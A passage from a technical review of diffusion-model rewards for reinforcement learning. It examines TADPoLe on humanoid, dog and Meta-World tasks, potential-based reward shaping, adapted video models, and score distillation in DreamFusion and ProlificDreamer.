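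Because the factors multiply, modest faults compound. If the head-height, torso and speed factors were all 0.8, their product would be about 0.51, giving a return of about 154 over 300 steps. A figure that walked perfectly for half the episode and then fell would earn about 150, and an upright figure that moved too slowly could earn a similar amount. These behaviours would look very different to a viewer, but their returns would be similar. Reporting average speed and head height separately would show how much of the gap comes from information that the frames do not contain.

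Text2Reward's results show that access to the sensors is not enough either. Its reward functions could use speed, direction and joint positions, but its humanoid achieved a return of only 3.4.

Luo and colleagues also plot the Video-TADPoLe reward and the simulator's return during training. They report that the two are positively correlated over all episodes, and take this as evidence that the reward is coherent. However, early episodes probably consist mostly of falling and later ones of staying upright, so both measures would rise even if the Video-TADPoLe reward didn't measure walking. A stronger test would compare episodes from the same stage of training, to see whether those with a higher Video-TADPoLe reward also involve faster or steadier walking.

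### Choosing the window

The search over windows of one, two, four and eight frames also affects how much can be concluded from the walking results. Luo and colleagues found that windows of eight or more frames consistently did worse. With those windows, the agent learned to repeat a coherent motion, but its pose matched the prompt less well. Four frames worked best for the dog.

Reporting the best window for each task makes the result look somewhat better than it would in a new experiment. Suppose windows of one, two and four frames were equally good for the humanoid, and scores for each varied across five runs with a standard deviation of 48. The highest of the three averages would then exceed the true average by about 18 points by chance. That is too little to erase the 120-point lead over ViCLIP-RM. But Luo and colleagues did not search for the best window for ViCLIP-RM, and used the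 eight frames its developers recommend.

Batches of runs differ by a similar amount. In the earlier comparison of normalizations, the dog averaged 81.2 over three seeds, against 60.2 over five here. As with the humanoid, the standard deviation shows that those three runs can't be among the five. Luo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### When the noun is enough

Luo and colleagues found it hard to control how much each word of the prompt contributes to the reward, and they warn that an agent may stand still because the reward reflects the noun. This warning could apply to any prompt describing movement. An agent trained on "a person walking" already looks like a person when it stands still, so it may earn most of the available reward without taking a step.

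An invented example shows how this could happen even if walking scores slightly higher. Suppose a frame scores 0.60 if the person is upright, 0.65 if they also appear to be walking, and 0.30 if they have fallen. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still for 300 steps returns 57.1, walking throughout returns 61.8, and walking for 100 steps and then falling returns 50.7. Walking is therefore better only if the agent falls in fewer than about 43% of episodes. If walking adds 0.01 instead of 0.05, that limit drops to about 10%.

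An agent falls often midway through training. It may learn to stand first, because standing brings a large gain in reward, and then lose reward by falling whenever it tries to walk. The agent would then settle for standing, even with a reward that correctly ranks walking higher. Kong and colleagues found that verbs often add little information to a caption, which suggests that the extra reward for walking could be small.

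An agent can score well by standing still if the prompt's noun, such as "person", accounts for most of the score. This differs from freezing in the best single frame, and scoring a window of frames only partly solves it. A video model can distinguish a still clip from a moving one, but both show a person, so the difference in score may be small. Video-TADPoLe's humanoid did learn to walk, so the extra reward for movement was large enough in at least some runs. Luo and colleagues do not say which prompts left an agent standing still, or how often this happened.

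A possible remedy is to reward only what the word "walking" adds to "a person", using the kind of single-word comparison that Kong and colleagues made on photographs. Luo and colleagues do not report testing this. The change might make the reward noisier, since the predictions for "a person" and "a person walking" probably differ less than those with and without a prompt.

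## Completing a manipulation task

Whether a manipulation task is complete depends on the simulator's state, and a rendered frame is only indirect evidence of that state. A robot arm that looks as if it is opening a door may have left the door shut. This is less of a problem for poses, since a simulated figure that looks as if it is kneeling has more or less done what the prompt asked.

The paper that introduced the Meta-World tasks, *Meta-World* (2019), typically defines success by the distance between an object and its goal position. In simplified form,

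success(s) = 1 if ‖p_object − p_goal‖ < δ, and 0 otherwise,

where the two positions belong to state s and δ is a tolerance. The arm's pose and the look of the scene play no part in this. The simulator has the positions as numbers. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, list the 39 values that describe a state, which include the coordinates of the gripper, one or two objects and the goal. A score computed from a frame has to infer the door's position from pixels, and a small handle carries little weight in it.

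The prompt makes this harder, because "opening a door" describes every moment of the attempt. A frame in which the gripper is only resting on the handle may fit the words better than the finished state, since a picture of someone opening a door usually shows a hand on the handle. Luo and colleagues used twelve Meta-World prompts, all of which name an activity rather than an end state.

### TADPoLe with a success signal

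Luo and colleagues replaced Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards with TADPoLe's score, keeping the settings they had used for poses. They trained ten seeds per task for 700,000 steps and tested each agent in 30 episodes. As in an earlier study, they also added the simulator's sparse success signal, multiplied by 2, to every method's reward. "TADPoLe" in these experiments therefore means the diffusion score plus the simulator's signal that the task is done.

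On the ten tasks in the main comparison, TADPoLe averaged 50.6% success and VLM-RM averaged 25.0%. The appendix adds two tasks that no method solved and a third group of agents, trained on the success signal alone. The table gives success rates in percent, with nonzero standard deviations over the ten seeds. The ten-task average for the success signal alone is calculated from the individual results.

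| Task | Success signal alone | With VLM-RM | With TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 0 | 0 | 40.0 ± 49.0 |
| Door Close | 99.7 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 39.8 | 100 |
| Drawer Open | 74.7 ± 28.7 | 10.0 ± 30.0 | 45.3 ± 46.6 |
| Drawer Close | 99.3 ± 2.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Window Open | 94.3 ± 5.8 | 9.7 ± 29.0 | 74.0 ± 37.9 |
| Window Close | 93.0 ± 16.9 | 0 | 30.0 ± 45.8 |
| Coffee Push | 46.3 ± 11.3 | 4.0 ± 12.0 | 18.6 ± 20.5 |
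| Button Press | 86.7 ± 29.1 | 30.0 ± 45.8 | 73.0 ± 38.5 |
| Soccer | 12.7 ± 14.1 | 5.3 ± 11.6 | 25.0 ± 15.4 |
| Lever Pull | 0 | 11.3 ± 18.3 | 0 |
| **Average of these ten** | 60.7 | 25.0 | 50.6 |
| Peg Insert Side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf Place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of all twelve** | 50.6 | 20.8 | 42.2 |

The figure 50.6% appears twice by coincidence, once for TADPoLe on ten tasks and once for the success signal alone on twelve. On the same ten tasks, the agents did 10 points better without the diffusion score. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. TADPoLe's lead over VLM-RM therefore reflects a smaller drop in performance, since adding its score to the success signal lowered results by 10 points and adding CLIP similarity lowered them by 36.

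The tasks on which TADPoLe did worse were ones that agents could already learn from the success signal alone. The success rate fell from 93% to 30% for closing the window and from 46% to 19% for pushing the coffee mug, both by more than three standard errors. The drops on Drawer Open, Window Open and Button Press are less certain. TADPoLe did better on Soccer and Door Open, where agents with only the success signal rarely or never succeeded.

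Door Open is the clearest case in TADPoLe's favour. An average success rate of 40% with a standard deviation of 49 is possible only if four agents opened the door in almost every test episode and six in almost none. None of the ten agents trained on the success signal alone opened it. If both rewards were equally likely to produce a successful agent, all four successes would come from agents trained with TADPoLe about 4% of the time. This is fair evidence for a real benefit, though a single agent trained with TADPoLe would still fail more often than not.

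The split suggests that the score may have drawn the arm to the door often enough for a few agents to open it by accident, after which they could learn from the success signal to repeat it. Agents that never opened it would stay at zero. Window Close shows the same split, with three agents near 100% and seven near zero, but the success signal alone had almost always been enough to learn that task.

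### What counts as solving a task

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the success signal alone has a higher average than TADPoLe, which they attribute to the power of sparse rewards on Meta-World. They still conclude that TADPoLe is a better dense reward than VLM-RM, which follows from the results. They also conclude that TADPoLe solves more tasks than the other approaches, but this depends on what counts as solving a task. TADPoLe's success rate is above zero on nine tasks, compared with eight for the success signal alone. Its success rate is above 50% on four tasks, compared with six for the success signal alone.

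They also take the main results as a sign that TADPoLe can replace hand-designed dense feedback, but the experiment can't establish this because it includes no agents trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards or on TADPoLe's score without the success signal. It does show that a diffusion model never trained on Meta-World can sometimes guide an arm through a task in an artificial-looking scene. Luo, Zeng and colleagues later reached higher success rates by adapting video models to the simulator.

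### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward to guide an agent can change which behaviour earns the most. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 on reaching its goal. To speed up learning, someone adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding in circles forever earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

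Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and for every move from state s to state s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

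Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, note that in episodes of finite length the potential of the final state must be set to zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, even if the potential is a bad guide to the task. In the bicycle example, this reward subtracts 3 points for each step away from the goal, so circling no longer produces a net gain.

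Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the task, an added reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. Whether it does so in a given task depends on the numerical values involved.

### Why TADPoLe's reward does not qualify

TADPoLe adds the score d(s′) of the new frame and subtracts nothing for the old one. For this to be potential-based, some Φ would have to satisfy d(s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every possible move. Suppose the arm can hold still in any state. Holding still in s gives d(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s), which fixes the potential as Φ(s) = −d(s)/(1 − γ). For a move from s to s′, the formula then becomes

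d(s′) = [d(s) − γd(s′)] / (1 − γ),

which simplifies to d(s′) = d(s). The score would have to be the same in every state that the arm can move between, and a constant score gives no guidance.

The arm, like the kneeling figure, therefore earns the score again at every step it holds a high-scoring pose. But to complete a manipulation task, the arm must move out of the pose in which it touches the handle.

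Suppose that hovering with the gripper on the handle scores 0.80 a step. Pulling the door open takes 20 steps, during which the arm hides the handle and the score falls to 0.60. Once the door is open, the score is 0.85. Without the success signal, an agent that opens the door loses 20 × 0.20 = 4 points compared with hovering, then gains 0.05 a step. Its total reward is therefore higher only if more than 4 / 0.05 = 80 steps remain after the door is open.

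Discounting raises the requirement, because the cost comes first. With γ = 0.99, the 20 steps cost

0.20 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 3.64,

and n steps with the door open gain

0.99²⁰ × 0.05 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / 0.01 ≈ 4.09 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

The two are equal at about n = 220. The result is also very sensitive to the final score. If the open door earned 0.84 instead of 0.85, finishing would never give the higher return at this discount factor, however long the episode. The score ranks the finished state highest in both cases, so a test on still images would not have revealed the problem.

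*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure a semantic trap, in which an agent pursues high rewards for intermediate steps at the expense of the task. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), another set of lecture slides, describes a soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball, which "vibrates" against it and never tries to score. Rewards computed from exact positions can fail too. Meta-World's first hand-written reward formulas used exact positions, and McLean and colleagues report that for some tasks, optimizing the formula never led to a high success rate.

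### What the success signal changes

The success signal should make finishing more attractive, but by how much depends on how often the agent receives it, which Luo and colleagues do not specify. If the agent gets 2 points at every step after the door opens, finishing overtakes hovering within about three steps and is clearly the better policy. If it gets 2 points only once, finishing still needs about 67 further steps to come out ahead at γ = 0.99. A single reward of 2 is worth no more than an extra 0.02 per step forever, so even a small preference for the wrong pose could outweigh it.

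A dense score can also do harm when finishing is the best policy, because the agent must first discover that finishing is best. Before its first success, an agent with only the success signal may try many motions, while one with a dense score soon learns that hovering earns reward. TD-MPC plans only five steps ahead, and in the example all five score lower if the arm starts to pull. The planner will therefore choose to hover unless its estimate of later rewards reflects some earlier success.

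This would explain why the losses occurred mainly on tasks that agents could learn without the score. It is still a hypothesis because Luo and colleagues report how often the agents succeeded, but not what they did when they failed. Plotting the score through one failed and one successful episode would show whether the failing arms had settled in a high-scoring pose. Random noise in the score might also have slowed learning without favouring any particular pose.

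### The same score as a potential

Müller and Kudenko come closest to testing whether the form of the reward is to blame. They used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, to choose which of two frames was nearer to the goal. They trained a small network to predict these choices, then added its output to a success signal either directly, as Luo and colleagues did with their score, or as a potential.

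Each version had five training runs per task. Adding the learned reward directly helped on Meta-World's window-opening task, about as much as the potential did, but interfered with learning to press a button and with two of three tasks in a simulated kitchen. The model's choices were no better than chance on opening a door (48.5% correct) and a drawer (47.7%). On those two tasks, agents did worse with the directly added reward than with the success signal alone, and slightly better with the potential. In a further test with 20 runs, the researchers reversed every label on the door task, and agents using the resulting potential still learned to open the door.

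The success signal in this study gave 1 point at every step after completion, so rewarding success often does not by itself make a directly added reward safe. However, many of Müller and Kudenko's agents trained with only the success signal never reached the goal, even on button and window tasks that Luo and colleagues' agents usually solved. The two groups used different learning algorithms, and a dense reward can help more when an agent succeeds less often without it.

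Other results on Meta-World are mixed. *PixL2R* (2020) found that adding a language-based dense reward to the success signal improved average performance across 16 selected scenarios. *MARVL* (2026) reports that two earlier visual rewards improved exploration, but that agents often stopped improving before they reached the best policy. In *MVR* (2026), agents trained on both a success signal and a visual reward succeeded 90% of the time at using a hammer but never at pushing an object back. That comparison included no agents trained on the success signal alone, so it doesn't show how much the visual reward contributed.

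In the hovering example, using the score as a potential would remove the reason to hover. Each step of hovering would earn 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.80 = −0.008. Starting to pull would earn about −0.21, and the move that completes the task would earn about 0.24. This requires the discount factor in the formula, which Parr notes people sometimes leave out. Without it, the added rewards have the same effect on the ranking of policies as the direct score divided by 100, so hovering keeps a much smaller advantage, which the success signal can more easily outweigh.

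The guarantee concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it, so a poor potential can still waste exploration. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct rewards without the guarantee. TADPoLe's random noise would add another difficulty, because two scores of the same frame may differ more than the scores of two consecutive frames. The program could store each frame's score and subtract the stored score at the next step, so that the noise cancels over the episode along with the potentials.

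Using the score as a potential also requires another reward, because a potential doesn't change how policies are ranked. For "a person kneeling", the simulator supplies no reward, so a figure that knelt and one that lay on the floor would have the same return from the same starting position. Using the score directly as the reward can teach an arm to hover, but it is also what lets TADPoLe teach a pose from a prompt alone.

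## Adapting the video model to the environment

AnimateDiff, the video model behind Video-TADPoLe, learned from web videos, few of which look like a simulated arm at a bare table. Some of the reward's failures may therefore come from this domain gap rather than from the score itself. Results on Self-Bench suggested that the gap matters for classification. Luo, Zeng and colleagues tested its effect on rewards by adapting the model to the simulator, keeping the reward formulas, and retraining the agents for Meta-World and for the walking humanoid and dog.

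### Three kinds of adaptation

AnimateDiff has about 1.5 billion parameters. The first adaptation finetunes its motion module, the layers that connect the frames, on captioned demonstrations with the usual denoising loss. For Meta-World, Luo, Zeng and colleagues used 25 expert videos of each of seven tasks. Finetuning on so few videos may make the model forget part of what it learned from the web.

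The second adaptation uses DreamBooth, a method that ties a rare word to a particular subject, and needs only about 20 still images. The captions take the form "a photo of [D] robot arm", where [D] is the rare word, and the reward later uses prompts such as "a [D] robot arm opening a door". Training updates the Stable Diffusion part but not the motion module, so the model learns what this arm looks like without any examples of how it moves.

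The third leaves AnimateDiff unchanged. Luo, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate video model of about 109 million parameters on the same demonstrations, with short prompts such as "door close". It works on the same latents as Stable Diffusion, so a program can add the two models' noise predictions together. They tried this in both directions. With the small model leading, the combined prediction is

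ε̃ = ε̂_small(x̃) + g [ε̂_small(x̃, y) + m ε̂_large(x̃, y) − ε̂_small(x̃)],

and with the large model leading, it is

ε̃ = ε̂_large(x̃) + g [ε̂_large(x̃, y) + m ε̂_small(x̃, y) − ε̂_large(x̃)].

Here x̃ is the noisy window of frames, g sets how strongly the prompt y affects the prediction, and m is the weight of the assisting model. The leading model supplies the unconditional prediction and most of the conditional one. The assisting model adds only its conditional prediction, multiplied by m. If m is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary classifier-free guidance with the leading model. The training commands in Luo, Zeng and colleagues' code set m to 0.1 in both directions when AnimateDiff provides the reward.

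The first formula comes from earlier work on video generation, which used it to transfer artistic styles from one model to another. Luo, Zeng and colleagues introduced the second, which they call inverse probabilistic adaptation.

### Results on Meta-World

Each version was used to train three agents on each of nine tasks. Of these tasks, only Door Close and Coffee Push had appeared in the adaptation videos. The table gives success rates in percent. The "other four" are Drawer Open, Coffee Push, Soccer and Button Press, and their averages are calculated from the published figures.

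| Task | Unadapted | Small model alone | Finetuned | Still images | Small model leads | Large model leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| Door Open | 0 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 65.6 |
| Window Close | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 98.9 |
| Window Open | 31.1 | 33.3 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Drawer Close | 98.9 | 74.4 | 95.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
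| Other four | 23.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| **All nine** | 39.8 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 40.2 | 68.3 |

The agents did best when the large model was the main model and the small one supported it. This was the only adapted version with some success on every task. Luo, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small model was trained on too few prompts to handle new ones, so it does less harm in the supporting role than as the main model.

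Results vary widely between runs. Every single-task figure between 30% and 34% in the table comes from one agent that nearly always succeeded and two that never did. The 65.6% on Door Open comes from two agents that succeeded and one that failed completely. The unadapted average has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the four-point gain from still images is not evidence of an improvement. The 28.5-point gain with the large model leading is at least two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck.

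A second experiment supports this. Luo, Zeng and colleagues replaced AnimateDiff with AnimateLCM, a video model that needs less computation, and the average success rate rose from 37.5% without adaptation to 65.2% with the large model leading. All three agents now opened the door in every test. Other results depended heavily on the video model. When the small model led, all three agents opened the window in every test with AnimateDiff, but none ever did with AnimateLCM. Without adaptation, success on Window Close rose from 33.3% with AnimateDiff to 98.9% with AnimateLCM. A success rate on one task with one video model is therefore weak evidence about the method in general.

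### Was there a success signal?

In the original TADPoLe experiments on Meta-World, every agent also received the simulator's sparse success signal. Luo, Zeng and colleagues say they follow the Video-TADPoLe set-up, with the same learning algorithm and settings, but they don't mention a success signal. The training commands in their code have no visible option for one, though the program could still add it by default.

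How impressive the 68.3% is depends on whether the later agents also received the success signal. In the original experiments by Luo and colleagues, agents trained on that signal alone averaged 67.4% on the same nine tasks. If the later agents received it too, the best adapted reward did about as well as no visual reward. If they didn't, a score computed from images matched a signal computed from exact positions, which would be a much stronger result than anything TADPoLe achieved on Meta-World.

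The failures don't settle the question. With the small model's reward alone, agents never closed the window, a task they usually learn from the success signal. But in the original experiments, CLIP similarity also kept agents from learning this task, even when the success signal was added.

### Results on walking

For walking, Luo, Zeng and colleagues adapted the models with 20 demonstrations or 20 still images and ran five seeds per version. The table shows returns calculated with the simulator's own formulas.

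| Reward model | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 145.8 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| Small model alone | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 76.2 ± 29.5 |
| Finetuned | 111.5 ± 106.4 | 44.6 ± 44.3 |
| Still images | 174.7 ± 42.7 | 117.9 ± 49.7 |
| Small model leads | 1.8 ± 0.2 | 11.3 ± 0.9 |
| Large model leads | 92.6 ± 51.1 | 88.7 ± 9.0 |

Still images gave the highest return on both bodies. The gain is only about one standard error for the humanoid but about two and a half for the dog. The result is surprising because the images contained no motion. A likely reason is that AnimateDiff had already learned how dogs walk from web videos, and the images helped it recognize this particular dog as one.

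The method that did best on Meta-World lowered the humanoid's return from 146 to 93 but raised the dog's from 60 to 89. The small model probably caused the humanoid's drop. It produced a return of 2.4 when used alone, even though it had trained on demonstrations of walking. Luo, Zeng and colleagues suspect that it is too small to model such complicated bodies.

With finetuning, the humanoid's standard deviation is almost as large as its average, so some agents must have walked well and others hardly at all. Luo, Zeng and colleagues still prefer finetuning for prompts outside the adaptation data. For their example, "a dog jumping", they show frames of a trained dog but give no success rate.

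The unadapted returns match the original Video-TADPoLe results almost exactly, so they probably come from those earlier runs. If so, the adapted and unadapted runs differ in more than the model. For example, the original dog did best with windows of four frames, while the adapted models scored eight frames at a time.

### Domain gap or score?

Finetuning and still images come closest to isolating the domain gap, because they change the model but not the form of the score. On Meta-World, finetuning changed average success by −9 points and still images by +4, neither much larger than its standard error. On walking, still images helped the dog considerably. If the domain gap were the main obstacle to manipulation, we would expect at least one of the two to clearly improve success on Meta-World as well.

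Coffee Push is the most informative task because the adaptation data included 25 expert videos of it. The success rate was 28.9% before finetuning and 30.0% after. When the small model trained on the same videos provided the only reward, the agent never succeeded. Either the models learned little from so few videos, or the score is a poor guide to this task even when the scene is familiar.

The combination with the large model leading is harder to interpret, because it can change the score as well as the model. Luo, Zeng and colleagues write out the reward formulas for a single model only. Suppose the program puts ε̃ in place of the conditional prediction and keeps the large model's unconditional one. The alignment term then becomes

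g² ‖ε̂_large(x̃, y) − ε̂_large(x̃) + m ε̂_small(x̃, y)‖².

The first two predictions nearly cancel, as they do in the original term, but nothing cancels the third. A noise prediction has a mean square of up to about 1, so with m = 0.1 the third prediction alone could contribute about 0.01 before multiplication by g². That is more than ten times the alignment term that gives a reward of 1 in TADPoLe. The reward could depend heavily on the size of the small model's prediction, or on how closely that prediction aligns with the prompt's effect on the large model. Some of the improvement might come from this change in the formula.

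A control experiment could separate the two explanations by training the small model on videos from a different simulator and combining it with AnimateDiff in the same way. If success still rose, familiarity with the scene could not be the reason.

### Better-looking videos

A model that generates convincing videos of the simulator has presumably closed much of the domain gap. Luo, Zeng and colleagues measured how convincing the videos were with FVD, a version of FID for video (lower is better). They also computed FVD for videos made by adding noise at level 700 to real frames and removing it under the prompt, which is closer to what the reward does. For tasks absent from the adaptation data, the table compares both measures with the average success of agents trained on the reward.

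| Model | FVD from pure noise | FVD from noised frames | Success as a reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 4,470 | 2,643 | 39.8 |
| Small model alone | 3,081 | 610 | 30.2 |
| Finetuned | 915 | 979 | 31.0 |
| Still images | 2,316 | 1,712 | 44.0 |
| Small model leads | 1,238 | 631 | 40.2 |
| Large model leads | 1,250 | 682 | 68.3 |

Neither measure predicts which reward works. The finetuned model generated the best videos from pure noise, and the small model restored noised frames best, but agents trained with either were less successful than those trained with the unadapted model. Luo, Zeng and colleagues argue that the two combinations' good restoration scores are consistent with the success of their best method. But the two combinations restore frames about equally well, and their success rates differ by 28 points. A useful reward requires a model that responds differently to good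 and bad attempts, and a model could restore both perfectly without doing so.

They noticed a similar mismatch when they used the models as planners. The model generates eight future frames from the current one, and a second network predicts which action would lead to the first of them. The finetuned model generated attractive videos, but planning with them was little more successful than planning with the unadapted model's. They conclude that the videos may look right while showing the wrong motion for the task.

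Planning and scoring also require different things from a model. The model adapted with still images was the second-best reward but couldn't produce useful plans. With the large model leading, agents trained on the reward opened the window 98.9% of the time, but the plans never opened it. Part of this difference may come from the weight m, which was 0.1 for the reward and 0.5 for planning. Luo, Zeng and colleagues describe such differences as difficult to explain.

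### What adaptation requires

An adapted reward is no longer zero-shot in TADPoLe's sense. The best Meta-World result required 175 expert videos, which raises the same difficulty as choosing noise levels from expert recordings.

The argument for adaptation is that demonstrations of a few tasks can be reused for many others. Seven of the nine tested tasks were new, and the large model combined with the small one had some success on all seven. However, the new tasks share the arm, table and camera with the old ones, and the door-opening and door-closing tasks use the same door. The results therefore support reuse within one simulator but don't show that it would work on a different robot.

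Data that is easier to collect might be enough. Luo, Zeng and colleagues retrained the small model on videos of an agent that took the expert's action 30% of the time and a random one otherwise. Success stayed about the same when the large model led, but they tested this only in planning. The 20 still images are even easier to collect because they require no competent agent, so they are the closest substitute for a zero-shot reward, at least for walking.

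### Later uses of adapted models

The same group developed the planner further in *Solving Robotic Tasks via Self-Adapting Improvement Loops with Internet Video Knowledge*, where the combined model plans, the robot acts, and the resulting videos become new training data for the small model. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025) continues this approach. Repeated updating could also suit a denoising reward, since the model would adapt to the frames that the current policy produces. But if the model trains on an agent's mistakes labeled with the task's prompt, it may learn to associate the prompt with those mistakes.

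Other researchers have used video models to generate a target for the agent instead of scoring its frames by denoising. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finetunes a video model on footage from the environment, much as Luo, Zeng and colleagues did, and then generates a video of the task from the prompt. One part of its reward uses the whole video, and another uses a goal image selected from the video with CLIP. *NIL* (2026) generates a single reference video with a pretrained model and trains a simulated body to imitate it, with a reward based partly on the similarity of video embeddings. A person can watch a generated video before training and reject it if it shows the wrong motion. A denoising reward can't be checked this way, so its mistakes may become visible only in the trained agent.

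## Score distillation and its failures

Some mistakes that a denoising reward can cause appeared earlier in computer graphics. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022), whose method inspired TADPoLe, used an unmodified text-to-image model to create 3D objects from prompts such as "a DSLR photo of a peacock on a surfboard". DreamFusion's faults are well documented, and the best known is an object with a face on every side.

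DreamFusion represents the object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that maps each point in space to a colour and a density. The NeRF's weights start random. In each of 15,000 iterations, the program places a camera and a light at random, renders a 64-by-64-pixel image, adds noise to it, and feeds the result and the prompt to Imagen's first network. It then adjusts the NeRF's weights. One object takes about an hour and a half on a machine with four chips, each rendering its own view.

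### From the denoising loss to the SDS gradient

Let θ be the NeRF's weights and x = g(θ) the picture rendered from them. An obvious way to improve the picture is to lower the usual denoising loss by changing θ while the diffusion model stays fixed:

L(θ) = E wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖², where xₜ = αₜ g(θ) + σₜε.

If wₜ absorbs the constants, the chain rule gives

∇L = E wₜ (ε̂ − ε) · ∂ε̂/∂xₜ · ∂x/∂θ.

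Here ε̂ − ε is the error in the noise prediction. The network's Jacobian, ∂ε̂/∂xₜ, describes how the prediction changes with the noisy picture, and ∂x/∂θ describes how the rendered picture changes with the NeRF's weights.

Poole and colleagues found that minimizing this loss gave unrealistic pictures, even when they optimized the pixels directly without any 3D object. The network's Jacobian is also expensive to compute and numerically unreliable at low noise levels. They therefore left it out:

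∇SDS = E wₜ (ε̂ − ε) · ∂x/∂θ.

Score distillation sampling (SDS) treats the error in the noise prediction as a correction to the picture and passes that correction back through the renderer, but not through the diffusion model.

The shortened formula is no longer the gradient of the denoising loss, but it is the gradient of something else. The noisy versions of a picture x follow a Gaussian distribution q, centred on αₜx with variance σₜ². Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution of noisy pictures under the prompt is

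KL = E [log q(xₜ | x) − log p(xₜ | y)].

The average of log q depends only on the width of the Gaussian, which θ does not affect, so it contributes no gradient. The gradient of log p(xₜ | y) with respect to xₜ is −ε̂/σₜ, and a small change in x moves xₜ by αₜ times as much. Hence

∇KL = (αₜ/σₜ) E ε̂(xₜ, t, y) · ∂x/∂θ.

Multiplying by wₜσₜ/αₜ gives the SDS gradient without its −ε term. The true noise ε averages to zero for any picture, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The subtraction also removes much of the random variation, because ε̂ and ε tend to be correlated. SDS is therefore gradient descent on a weighted divergence between the noised renderings and the model's distribution, to the extent that the trained network's predictions are accurate.

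### One picture and two peaks

Since the average of log q is fixed, SDS can lower the divergence only by making the noised picture more probable. Covering the full range of pictures that fit the prompt does not lower it. Statisticians call such an objective mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the probability density.

The earlier example with two equally likely pictures, −1 and +1, shows the effect. The average SDS correction is proportional to x minus the network's average estimate of the clean picture, so each step moves x towards that estimate. If each step moves x all the way to the estimate, then at noise level 100, with Stable Diffusion's constants, a picture that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.43, then 0.77, 0.97 and 0.99. One that starts at −0.2 ends up near −1. Ordinary sampling would produce both pictures equally often, but a single optimized picture settles on whichever is nearer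 to its starting point.

With more noise, the two peaks merge. At the level where α = σ, a picture that starts at +1 moves to 0.55, then 0.32, then 0.19, and continues towards 0, which is halfway between the two pictures and resembles neither. Real pictures usually differ in far more than one number, so their peaks stay separate until much higher noise levels. DreamFusion draws noise levels from almost the whole range, so both effects can influence its results.

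### Over-smoothing and over-saturation

At low guidance weights, SDS produces pictures with too little detail. Poole and colleagues attribute this to mode seeking, in which SDS moves toward the most probable picture, even though that picture may look nothing like a typical one. For example, if a latent consisted of 16,384 independent standard normal numbers, its most probable value would be all zeros, but almost every sample would lie about 128 away from it. Karczewski and colleagues searched for the most probable images and found blank and blurry pictures, which suggests that trained models have the same property.

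DreamFusion counters the smoothing with a guidance weight of 100, whereas image generators typically use 5 to 30. This high weight over-saturates colours. If the network estimates a pixel's redness as 0.60 with the prompt and 0.59 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1, guidance adds 100 times the difference to the first estimate. The target becomes 1.60, so the pixel moves towards the maximum. The NeRF can't output a colour above 1, and Poole and colleagues suggest this may be why such high weights don't cause severe artifacts. Dynamic thresholding, which rescales extreme pixel values, reduced the over-saturation in flat pictures but did not solve it for NeRFs.

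Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, introduced variational score distillation (VSD), which works at an ordinary guidance weight of 7.5. They replace the true noise in the SDS formula with the prediction of a second network:

∇VSD = E wₜ [ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε̂ᵣ(xₜ, t, c, y)] · ∂x/∂θ.

The second network, ε̂ᵣ, is usually a lightly modified copy of the diffusion model. The program alternates between training this network on renderings of the current object, with the camera position c as an extra input, and updating the object. The correction now depends on how the distribution of noisy renderings differs from the original model's distribution of noisy pictures. SDS is the special case in which there is only one object and the second network is perfect, because a perfect network that is always given the same picture from a given camera position can calculate the noise exactly.

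Wang, Lu and colleagues also optimized flat pictures of a hamburger, a horse and a monster truck, to rule out the 3D representation as the cause of the faults. The VSD pictures were realistic, while the SDS pictures were still over-smoothed and over-saturated. It is less clear why VSD does better. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a single object, VSD and SDS minimize the same divergence up to a constant, so the improvement must come from something else. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the learned network generalizes better than the exact noise.

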